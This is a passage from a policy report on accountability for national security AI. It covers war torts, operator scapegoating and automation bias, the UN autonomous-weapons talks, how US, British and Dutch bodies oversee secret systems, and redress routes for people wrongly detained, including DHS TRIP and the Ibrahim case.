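War torts would give a defence ministry a reason to look for errors nobody had thought of yet, as strict liability does for a contractor. The incentive would be weaker for a ministry because it pays with public money. It would also depend on which weapons the rule covered. Suppose a mission would kill four civilians on average with ordinary artillery and two with an autonomous weapon, and the state pays $1 million per death only when an autonomous weapon caused it. The state would then pay no damages if it used artillery, but $2 million on average if it used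 the safer weapon. The 2022 version avoids this problem by covering every weapon.

A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof means war torts to complement criminal law, so a payment would not excuse a crime, but there may be no crime to prosecute. An enemy could also place military equipment among civilians to increase what an attacker would owe. When both sides fire on a city, it may be impossible to tell whose weapon destroyed a particular house. The largest obstacle is that states have to consent, including those that fight most and would therefore owe the most.

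### The person nearest the machine

When a system does something terrible that no one intended, people still look for someone to punish. The legal scholar John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016 and warned that it could lead to scapegoating. The most likely scapegoat is whoever was supervising the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

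A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen, and also that the operator may not be innocent. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

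Psychologists have known about that complacency for decades. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a mostly reliable automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of them. The instruments worked in both groups, so the students with the aid could have noticed those events by checking the instruments.

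Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, and those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much. This overtrust levelled off among people who knew more. One afternoon of training might therefore make an agency's officers worse at supervising AI, although an experiment with the general public is only modest evidence about professionals.

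Agencies nonetheless often treat human oversight as the answer. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty software and shift responsibility for it.

Giving the supervisor a larger role makes the decision easier to explain but makes it harder to say who is legally responsible for it, a trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues described in 2025. They also warned that many oversight failures are outside the supervisor's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

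Before holding a supervisor to account, an inquiry should ask whether they had enough time and information to disagree, and whether they could have done so without being punished. The officer who had 40 seconds to decide about the nurse, with only a red banner to go on, had neither the time nor the information. The person who designed the screen and the one who set the staffing levels probably bear more responsibility.

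### Commanders and agency heads under NSPM-11

NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for complying with its policies. This is better than leaving all responsibility with the operator, because an agency head can pay for tests, hire officers or refuse to launch. The rule also fits how armed forces already work and prevents senior officials from blaming the contractor.

Whether officials are accountable depends on whom they have to answer to. The memorandum gives injured people no enforceable rights, so in practice officials answer mostly to their own superiors and ultimately to the President, who has also told them to adopt AI without delay. Superiors will complain immediately about a slow launch, but a wrongful detention may not come to light for years, and by then the official responsible may have moved to another post.

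Being responsible for compliance is also different from being responsible for outcomes. An agency head could follow every policy on the night of the earthquake, because the system worked as specified and nobody was required to forecast its errors. The rule could turn senior officials into crumple zones too. A commander can't inspect a commercial model's training data, and if the contract doesn't require the supplier to share its test results, he may answer for risks that only the supplier could have known. The governance policy ordered by the White House could correct some of this by requiring a named official to accept a written forecast before launch and explain any large departure from it to someone outside the agency.

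### Predictability in the UN talks

Governments have discussed similar rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft by the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, would bar states from using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. This is a standard of predictability, but the draft does not specify how accurately the effects must be anticipated. The draft would also require states to restrict a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and to ensure that the weapon could not significantly change its own mission through learning.

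Under the draft, states and individuals remain responsible because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure that individuals are accountable through a human chain of command, and must have internal procedures for investigating possible violations. This rules out blaming the weapon but does not settle which person should answer, so a state might try to comply by naming an operator with little real control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the experts in March, says that accountability can be meaningful only if human control is meaningful too.

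By July 2026 the draft had an explicit clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged governments to keep it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) tied the clause to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks and argued that testing in realistic and variable conditions helps make human control meaningful. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Other objects may no longer be in military use when the weapon finds them, as when a bus that carried soldiers in the morning later carries only civilians.

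American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day of the September session, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and another that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed references to explainability, traceability, design and development. The text still said that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

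The experts adopted this version by consensus on 4 September. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it still required people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, and that it included measures on responsibility. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and argued that such weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard.

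The deletions are partly defensible, because "predictable" means little without an agreed way to measure it, and existing law already prohibits attacks whose effects nobody can limit. But the deleted wording would have given developers an international standard to design for, and traceability would have helped investigators find out whose decision caused a death. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

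The review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed talks on one, to finish by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any state could block them. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and early on Saturday 21 November the delegates settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". What the instrument will contain and whether it will be binding are still undecided. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is also unimpressed, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

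Even a strong treaty of this kind would have left out much of national security AI. The experts' December draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. It would not cover targeting software whose recommendations a person approves, or any of the AI used at the border.

Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did so with the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those two countries would not bind the armed forces that objected to the word "predictable", but contractors that wanted to sell to the treaty's members would have to meet whatever standard those members set.

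## Oversight of systems that are secret

A standard for predictability affects a secret system only if someone outside the agency can check whether the system meets it. Journalists, researchers and opposition politicians can do some of that checking for ordinary government software. When the public can't see a system, or doesn't know it exists, the job falls to a few people with security clearances, who may work for the agency, a legislature or an independent commissioner.

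### What an overseer needs

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether officers using the traveller system wrongly detain more people than the agency forecast. To find out, and to do something about it, the overseer needs five things:

- Independence: someone whose promotion depends on the official who launched the system has a reason not to find wrongful detentions.
- Clearance: without permission to read secret material, the overseer may never learn that the system exists.
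- Access to logs and test results: a briefing from the agency covers only what the agency knows and chooses to tell.
- Technical staff: somebody has to notice that the tests left out commuters, which is not obvious from a page of accuracy figures.
- Power to stop or correct a use: otherwise the agency can agree with every finding and carry on as before.

Existing bodies mostly have some of these but not all:

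| Overseer | Independent | Cleared | Sees logs and tests | Technical staff | Can stop or correct a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's own AI office | No | Yes | Partly | Few | Only if superiors agree |
| Pentagon's inspector general | Mostly | Yes | Yes, unless the secretary objects | Some | No |
| Congress | Yes | Yes | On request | Few | Yes, by law or budget |
| US government auditors | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but less in intelligence agencies | Yes | No |
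| UK surveillance commissioner | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Six advisers | Can refuse warrants |
| UK Parliament's intelligence committee | Mostly | Yes | Unless ministers refuse | Few | No |
| Dutch board that approves in advance | Yes | Yes | Only what a request contains | One member in three | Yes, before use |
| Dutch committee that reviews afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes, directly | Can hire experts | In some cases |

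### Overseers in the United States

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees the safety of the department's AI through its Responsible AI programme. The office is also responsible for getting AI into use across the department, so it is not independent. In August 2025 the deputy defence secretary, who had supervised the office, moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this as an effective demotion, though supporters expect it to bring research closer to use in the field. Hegseth later told the same under secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements, so anyone in the AI office who thinks a launch is premature now has to persuade the official responsible for removing obstacles to it.

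An inspector general investigates a department from within but also reports to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with security clearances and broad rights to see documents. The defence secretary can halt an inquiry to protect national security, but Congress must be told. The President can dismiss an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

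Two months before that dismissal, the DoD Inspector General's office published *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024). The investigators had planned to examine both the Pentagon AI office's policies and the AI products it was buying and developing, but the policies were so overdue that they examined nothing else. The AI office's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later, and other officials were unsure what the office was responsible for. It made sense to address the policies first, but the evaluation did not check how any product behaved.

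Congress has the strongest powers, because it can change the law, cut a budget or demand documents. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate armed services committees both included provisions on AI governance, and on teams to assess and oversee models, in their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. But Congress closed its technology advisory office in 1995 and depends heavily on what agencies tell it.

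The Pentagon now uses AI to write some of its reports to Congress. The number of reports that Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, Fortune (2026) reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who now supervises the AI office, said that AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. Staff could use some of the time saved to check the draft. If they don't, a committee may have to rely on an unchecked AI-written report to learn about another AI model's errors.

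Congress gets much of its technical help from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), especially now that the Pentagon's independent weapons test office has fewer staff. GAO has its own technologists, and a president cannot easily remove its head. But intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits, and GAO can only recommend changes.

### GAO's study of the Pentagon in October 2026

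GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers how the Pentagon puts Responsible AI into practice. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Other federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but GAO noted in 2025 that the Pentagon is exempt, so outsiders have no list to check the number against.

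A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for Responsible AI, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 the AI office had filled three, and its officials thought it was unlikely to fill the others during its restructuring. The armed services and defence agencies do most of this work on their own systems, but the three people in these posts still amount to one for every 126 reported uses. The department also drew up a plan in 2022 with 64 pieces of work, 29 of which were unfinished in April 2026.

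A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, had got in the way. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap, officials from four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, struggled to find out what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. If one service had worked out a good way to forecast its systems' errors, the others might not have heard about it. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it has no charter.

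GAO also asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI use each:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine yes |
| Does guidance set up oversight activities, or begin to? | Seven yes |
| Do any requirements for this use match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
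| Has the office identified risks in operation? | Six yes, four no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs? | Seven yes, three did not know |

Ten uses out of at least 378 cannot represent the whole department. The four with no matching requirements may have gone through safety tests under another name. The respondents answered between June and August 2025, so their answers do not show what the January 2026 strategy changed.

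Two of the comments are especially relevant to secret systems. A Marine Corps respondent said the tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified networks, where outsiders are least able to make up for the lack of them. An Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data or algorithms. Even an overseer with full access to the Air Force's files would have the same difficulty unless the contract required the supplier to hand over its test results.

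GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with its staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email, but both remain open. In August 2024 the department sent GAO a plan in response to an earlier recommendation that it set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, but by September 2025 it had sent nothing further. GAO cannot enforce its recommendations, so in the October report it suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier ones on AI.

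### How the January 2026 strategy redefined Responsible AI

The original programme grew out of the Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020. In 2021 the deputy defence secretary organised it around six tenets, including governance, trust among the troops and a trained workforce. Officials meant it partly to speed up the adoption of AI, which they expected to be faster if people trusted the technology.

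In the Department of War's January strategy (2026), Hegseth put his changes under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave the AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity as a main criterion for buying models, and ordered it to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

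Defense One (2026) counted Responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy set out to eliminate, but Hegseth kept the name and changed what it requires. The older version mainly covered how the department tests, governs and monitors its systems, while the new passage covers what a supplier has put into a model or its terms of use. A model with no political slant and no usage limits would satisfy the new requirements even if nobody could predict its errors. Hegseth did not formally repeal the 2020 principles, which include reliability, but an official who wants to delay a system's launch because of them now has a weaker case.

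The change has some merit, because unexpected refusals also make a model less predictable. A benchmark for objectivity could also help an overseer if it measured how often a model states falsehoods. But Hegseth also told the AI office to track how fast projects deploy their systems and to rank many of them by "speed and impact". An overseer who received only those figures would know how quickly the department was adopting AI but very little about how often the AI went wrong.

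NSPM-11 adds little outside oversight. In it, the White House promises "rigorous oversight" but gives no role to Congress or inspectors general. Guidance under the Biden administration's memorandum had required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year. NSPM-11 rescinded that guidance, so a similar duty would have to come from the new governance policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to rights. That criticism is harsh, because the memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance, but the memorandum leaves agencies largely to oversee themselves.

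### The British commissioner and the parliamentary committee

In Britain, senior judges called Judicial Commissioners must approve many surveillance warrants before an agency can act on them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges, and his inspectors check afterwards how agencies used their powers. His office's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records more than 300,000 approved applications and warrants and 393 inspections in a year, across some 600 public authorities.

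The Commissioner has good access to documents but has been denied it at least once. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let him see certain assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. He challenged the refusal and received the assessments in September 2024. The Home Secretary sets his budget and also signs some of the warrants his judges review, which is a weak point in his independence. The budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and his office warned that further cuts might make inspections less frequent or less thorough.

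IPCO published two documents about AI in spring 2025 (IPCO, 2025). It examines AI that agencies use to apply for surveillance powers, carry out surveillance, analyse what they collect, or decide what to keep, share or delete. That includes AI features in ordinary commercial software, which an agency might otherwise not think to mention. Inspectors now use this framework on their visits. The framework focuses mainly on whether AI makes an intrusion into privacy larger, faster or deeper, but a system can be quite unpredictable without doing any of these.

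The Commissioner also has a Technology Advisory Panel of six experts. Computer Weekly asked whether they are able to oversee the intelligence agencies, and six is a small number for 600 authorities. The panel has, however, produced a practical guide to judging whether an AI model is proportionate. UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* explains that the guide contains questions for four stages of a model's life. At the first stage, an agency has to consider its policy for retraining and testing the model. A question about expected errors would fit easily at that stage.

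Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the policies, spending and operations of MI5, MI6, GCHQ and several other bodies, including Defence Intelligence. Its nine members come from both Houses and read highly classified material under the Official Secrets Act. But ministers can withhold sensitive information from them, and the Prime Minister can remove passages from their reports. The committee mostly examines operations after they have ended, and it can't stop one that is under way. Its best-known recent inquiries have been about countries such as China and Iran rather than technologies.

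In the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), its chairman, Lord Beamish, called the committee "the only body which can scrutinise" the intelligence community. The Commissioner's inspectors might dispute that, but the committee covers policy and spending, which they do not. Neither the committee nor the Commissioner would normally examine targeting software that the Army uses in battle, or the invented border agency's system if it ran on ordinary booking records.

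### Approval in advance and review afterwards in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has a separate body for each kind of review. When the civilian or military intelligence service wants to hack a computer or tap a cable, it first needs a minister's consent. A board called the TIB then decides whether the minister acted lawfully, and the service generally can't start until the board approves. Two of the board's three members have long experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert.

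In 2025 the board considered 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful. It rejected more than half of those at least partly because the intrusion was out of proportion to its purpose. Others had avoidable faults, such as missing information. The services corrected almost 70% of the rejected requests, in some cases by narrowing the operation, and the board then approved them. The remaining requests, about one a week, stayed blocked.

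The board already asks for something close to a forecast. In one case, the military service asked to hack a target without describing the specific technical risks, although the board knew that some had been identified. The board ruled the request unlawful because neither the minister nor the board could judge whether the hack was proportionate without knowing those risks. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that knew its software often misidentified commuters as smugglers and left this out of its application.

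Permission usually lasts three months. A service that wants to use a method again within a year has to describe what the method produced last time. An agency could be required to compare its forecast with the results at the same point, and to give a good explanation for continuing to use a system whose errors had moved outside the expected range.

The second body, the CTIVD, reviews what the services do during and after an operation. It can search their computer systems directly, enter their premises and hire experts. Their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. In its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, it announced an inquiry into the services' use of AI and automated data analysis. It assesses whether the services act lawfully and leaves their effectiveness to others, so it would probably have to treat unforeseen errors as a question of proportionality or care.

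Direct access lets the committee find things that no application would contain. For example, it discovered that the civilian service did not record one disclosure of personal data until four years after making it. But most of the committee's findings are recommendations. Ministers accepted, in whole or in part, most of its advice on how the services handle very large datasets, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

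When AI is unpredictable, review before launch and review afterward each make up for a weakness in the other. Before launch, a board could refuse permission until the border agency had simulated a natural disaster, but it could not examine the relief workers' referrals, because they would not have happened yet. A later reviewer could find all of them in the logs, but by then some of the relief workers would have been detained overnight.

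Since July 2024, a temporary law has replaced advance approval with later review for some powers used against foreign cyber threats, and has given the second body binding authority over those powers. The Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025) explains that the services carried out the first evaluation of this law themselves, with the overseers' views attached. The government now plans to merge the two bodies. The merger could help with AI because the people who approved a forecast would also see how it turned out, but they might be slow to admit that they should have refused it.

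### Delay and leaks

Agencies object mainly that outside oversight slows operations and gives more people the chance to leak. Bodies whose members hold security clearances already review some of the most secret surveillance, so their record is a partial test of both objections.

The Dutch board handles about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's consent. In an emergency, a minister can give consent orally and the service can start at once. The board reviews the decision afterwards, and if it finds the consent unlawful, the service has to destroy whatever it collected. The services used the emergency procedure for only 2.9% of requests in 2025, so the ordinary procedure seems fast enough for most purposes. Oversight has still delayed some operations, because the board has had to write longer decisions since ministers gained a right of appeal under the temporary law. The board can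 also be wrong, and in 2025 the country's highest administrative court overturned one of its rulings because the board had misunderstood what the minister had approved.

A week would be too long for a targeting system that produces a recommendation every 86 seconds. An overseer would have to approve the system and the range of its expected errors in advance, then check a sample of its decisions later. The advance approval would delay the system's deployment but not individual strikes.

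The record on leaks is less complete, because nobody publishes a full list. Overseers have occasionally been the source. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read an unpublished draft report. But people inside the agencies leak too, and they far outnumber the overseers. In October 2023 Dutch police arrested two people suspected of leaking state secrets, which both had obtained through work for the government's counter-terrorism coordinator. When thousands of people already have access, a dozen cleared reviewers add little risk of leaks, particularly if they read the files on the agency's own computers and take no copies.

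Oversight of surveillance shows that outsiders can review secret activities without making them impossible, but it doesn't show that the existing bodies could review AI well. Most of them were set up to judge whether an agency may collect information, and judging what software will do with that information takes different skills and evidence.

### Predictability as a standing item

Overseers could get that evidence if agencies had to report on predictability at fixed intervals. Before launching a system, the agency would give the overseer a dated forecast of its errors, which it could not then rewrite. At the end of each period it would report the results beside the forecast. For the traveller system, an invented report might look like this:

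| Item | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong referrals | 900 to 1,100 | 1,020 |
| Commuters among them | At most 150 | 310 |
| Wrongful detentions | 350 to 450 | 405 |
| Updates to the model | Tests repeated after each one | Two updates, one not tested |

An overseer who received only the totals would see nothing unusual. The second line shows that the system has started to pick out commuters, and the last line suggests where to look for the cause.

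The overseer should also check some cases independently. Suppose the agency reports that only 1% of the referrals it was sure about were wrong. If that is true, a random sample of 300 of those referrals should contain about three errors, and would contain ten or more only about once in 1,000 samples. A small team could examine 300 cases in a few weeks, so an overseer can be much smaller than the agency. The figures should come directly from the logs, especially if the agency uses AI to write its reports.

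With hundreds of systems, the overseer would have to be selective. It might require full reports only for systems that can lead to someone being detained, put on a watch list or attacked, while a chatbot that summarises supply reports would need only a line in a register. The overseer and the agency should agree in advance what happens when a result falls outside its range. A small departure might require a written explanation, and a large one could mean suspending the system until it is approved again. Only an overseer with the power to stop an agency from using a system could enforce this, so in the United States the rule would probably have to come from Congress, with GAO checking the figures.

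The British and Dutch bodies could start sooner. The Commissioner's inspectors already ask about AI and could also ask for the forecast, at least where an agency uses AI with surveillance powers. The Dutch board could ask for one with every application and renewal. Both bodies would need more technical staff.

An overseer could publish some of the results. It might announce, for example, that 31 of the 40 most serious systems stayed within their forecasts last year, without naming any of them or describing how they fail. A traveller could then learn how well the agencies generally understand their own software, but she would still need a court or tribunal to find out whether it had made a mistake about her.

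## Redress for people harmed by an error

A traveller who wants redress for her detention has to learn that software was involved, find a body that can hear her case, get evidence, have her records corrected and obtain compensation. She can fail at any of these steps, and most routes to redress in Britain and the United States help with only some of them.

| Route | Harm it covers | Correction | Money |
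|---|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Covert surveillance and the conduct of the intelligence services | Can have data destroyed | Can award compensation |
| UK civil courts | Unlawful detention, negligence | Can declare a detention unlawful | Damages |
| US traveller redress programme | Trouble at airports and borders | Can correct watchlist and screening records | None |
| US federal courts | Breaches of the Constitution or a statute | Can order agencies to correct records | Sometimes |
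| US Foreign Claims Act | Harm abroad outside combat | None | Up to $100,000, or more with higher approval |
| US condolence payments | Civilian harm in military operations | None | Voluntary |

### Learning that software was involved

Suppose software wrongly flags a nurse on her commute, and officers detain her overnight. Nobody tells her about the software, so she assumes an officer picked her out and complains about him. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but not where the national security exemption applies.

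In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell people about a serious error in the use of surveillance powers if he judges it to be in the public interest. His office, IPCO, found 14 serious errors in 18 investigations in 2019. In 2023 it investigated 11 possible serious errors, and the Commissioner decided that the people affected should know in two cases, one of which was a wrongful arrest, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* describes nine more investigations into errors with communications data, after which nobody received a letter about the error. Police trying to help people in crisis had gone to the wrong address, and the Commissioner judged that the people who lived there had not suffered significant harm.

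The duty to tell people about an error probably would not apply if a contractor's AI model misread data that an agency had lawfully collected. It did not apply in early 2024, when a telecoms operator's faulty retrieval system gave anomalous records to every police force. The fault lay in the operator's system and no public authority had broken the rules, so it was not a "relevant error". IPCO checked that nobody had suffered harm, but its role was limited.

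An agency could close much of this gap by adding a standard sentence to the release form stating that software contributed to the decision. Smugglers would get the same form, but most of them probably already assume that border agencies use software.

### Tribunals and closed hearings in Britain

The nurse then has to work out where to bring her case. Only the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear human rights claims against MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, but it cannot hear claims for torts such as false imprisonment. If border officers detained her because of a tip from MI5, she might have to take her human rights claim to the tribunal and her false imprisonment claim to an ordinary court.

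In an English court, someone detained by mistake would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The agency would have to show that the law allowed the detention, and it may succeed if the information its officers had gave them reasonable grounds for suspicion. A screen that exaggerates the software's confidence could therefore help make a mistaken detention lawful.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal makes evidence easier to get. In *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a lecture given just after seven years as its president, Lord Justice Singh (2025) explained that people who complain often need only describe what happened as best they can. The tribunal then investigates. Agencies must give it the documents it asks for, and it can send the Commissioner's inspectors on an unannounced visit. If it sits without the complainant, it usually appoints a lawyer to cross-examine the agency's witnesses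 and argue for more disclosure. Complaining is free, according to the tribunal.

Few complaints succeed. Singh expected about 450 in 2025, and said the tribunal dismisses the vast majority as "frivolous or vexatious". Those dismissals may be fair, since many people who think they are under surveillance are not. Other complainants receive "no determination in favour", which can mean the agency had no interest in them or that it acted lawfully. Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained* attributes these ambiguous rulings to the government's policy of neither confirming nor denying surveillance. It adds that the tribunal's predecessor for intercepted communications never upheld a complaint. The present tribunal upholds some and has awarded compensation.

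A bigger obstacle for victims of unpredictable AI is that the tribunal judges whether an agency acted lawfully. If the agency tested its software properly and it still made an unforeseen error about the nurse, she might lose her case and never learn about the error.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets judges in the ordinary courts hear sensitive evidence in closed session. The claimant and her lawyers have to leave, and a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents her interests. After seeing the secret evidence, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with her. If the secret evidence includes a claim that a nurse meets a known smuggler every Tuesday, the advocate can't simply ask her whether he is one of her patients.

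Such cases can also take many years. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts 13 applications for closed proceedings in the year to June 2025, 12 of them from ministers. It also lists older cases. In one, two people sued the Northern Ireland police for wrongful arrest. The police applied for closed proceedings in January 2016, and the court dismissed both claims in spring 2025. In another, a man sued for false imprisonment and assault. The police applied in May 2017, the court agreed in September 2021, and the case was still open in June 2025.

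Few people would spend nine years pursuing the £10,000 that a night in a cell is worth in the running example. Closed evidence may not explain all of that delay, however, and without closed hearings some claims might fail, as they can under the American state secrets privilege.

### The American programme for travellers

The US Department of Homeland Security runs a Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, known as DHS TRIP. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) sets out how it works for citizens and permanent residents:

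1. The traveller applies to the department and describes what happened.
2. If she seems to match an entry on the terrorist watchlist, the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, reviews the entry with the agency that nominated it.
3. The department sends her a letter. It may include a number to enter when she books flights, so that screeners stop confusing her with somebody else.
4. If she is on the No Fly List, she can ask for confirmation and, where possible, for the reasons. She can then send evidence in reply.
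5. The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) keeps her on the list, removes or downgrades her, or sends the case back to the Center.

The later steps date from 2015, after a court held that the old letters, which neither confirmed nor denied anything, violated due process.

From December 2021 to September 2023, US citizens and residents made about 20,000 inquiries, and 289 of these concerned the watchlist. The government removed 88 of the people in this group from the watchlist, downgraded nine and found that it had confused 21 with somebody else. So about four in ten had their position corrected or improved. This suggests that the programme is worth using, but it does not show that four in ten watchlist entries are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to apply and some entries were justified when an agency made them.

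It works less well for people who want reasons. Of the nine who asked for them in that period, one was downgraded and eight were still waiting at the end. GAO made 24 recommendations, including deadlines for each stage, but by August 2025 the agencies had fully implemented only one. The watchlist includes more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. Most are foreigners, who do not have the same right to reasons.

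The programme may also have nothing to correct if a predictive model caused the problem. A Senate report covered by CBS News found at least 22 reasons for screening a traveller, only some of which involve the watchlist, and travellers can't tell which one applied. If a model referred the nurse because of her travel pattern, staff who searched the watchlist would find no entry for her. Most other complaint routes lead back to the programme. GAO found that information centres usually send watchlist complaints to DHS TRIP, and that an inspector general can investigate a complaint but may be unable to provide a remedy.

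A traveller who is denied redress can go to court, but may need two courts. Saad Bin Khalid, an American citizen, could not board a flight from Pakistan in 2019. He applied for redress, but in June 2022 the head of the TSA ordered that he stay on the No Fly List. In *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that he could not challenge his place on the wider watchlist in a trial court while that order stood. Only an appeals court can order his removal from the No Fly List, and the D.C. Circuit declined to do so on the same day. The majority considered the obstacle temporary because he can apply for redress again.

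In her dissent from the D.C. Circuit (2026) ruling, Judge Pillard notes that the Center answers the TSA's questions without routinely sending all the intelligence behind its answers. AI could make this weakness worse. If an answer rested partly on a model's score, the official making the final decision might not know that the score existed or how often such scores are wrong.

### Nine years to correct one form

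Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how far a single mistake can spread, though the mistake was human and did not involve AI. In November 2004 an FBI agent accidentally put Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List by filling in a form incorrectly. According to Just Security, the form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should not appear, and he did the opposite.

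On 2 January 2005 she arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter. She needed a wheelchair after recent surgery. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then told her that she was off the list, and she flew the next day. But at the end of January the State Department revoked her visa. One official wrote that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new one. In March an airline refused to let her board a flight back to the United States.

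She applied for redress that month. Officials replied almost a year later, saying only that they had corrected her records if a correction was warranted. She sued in 2006, and the case went to an appeals court twice before the trial in December 2013. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him, eight years after he made it. By then other defendants had paid her settlements, and the remaining issue was whether the government had to correct its records.

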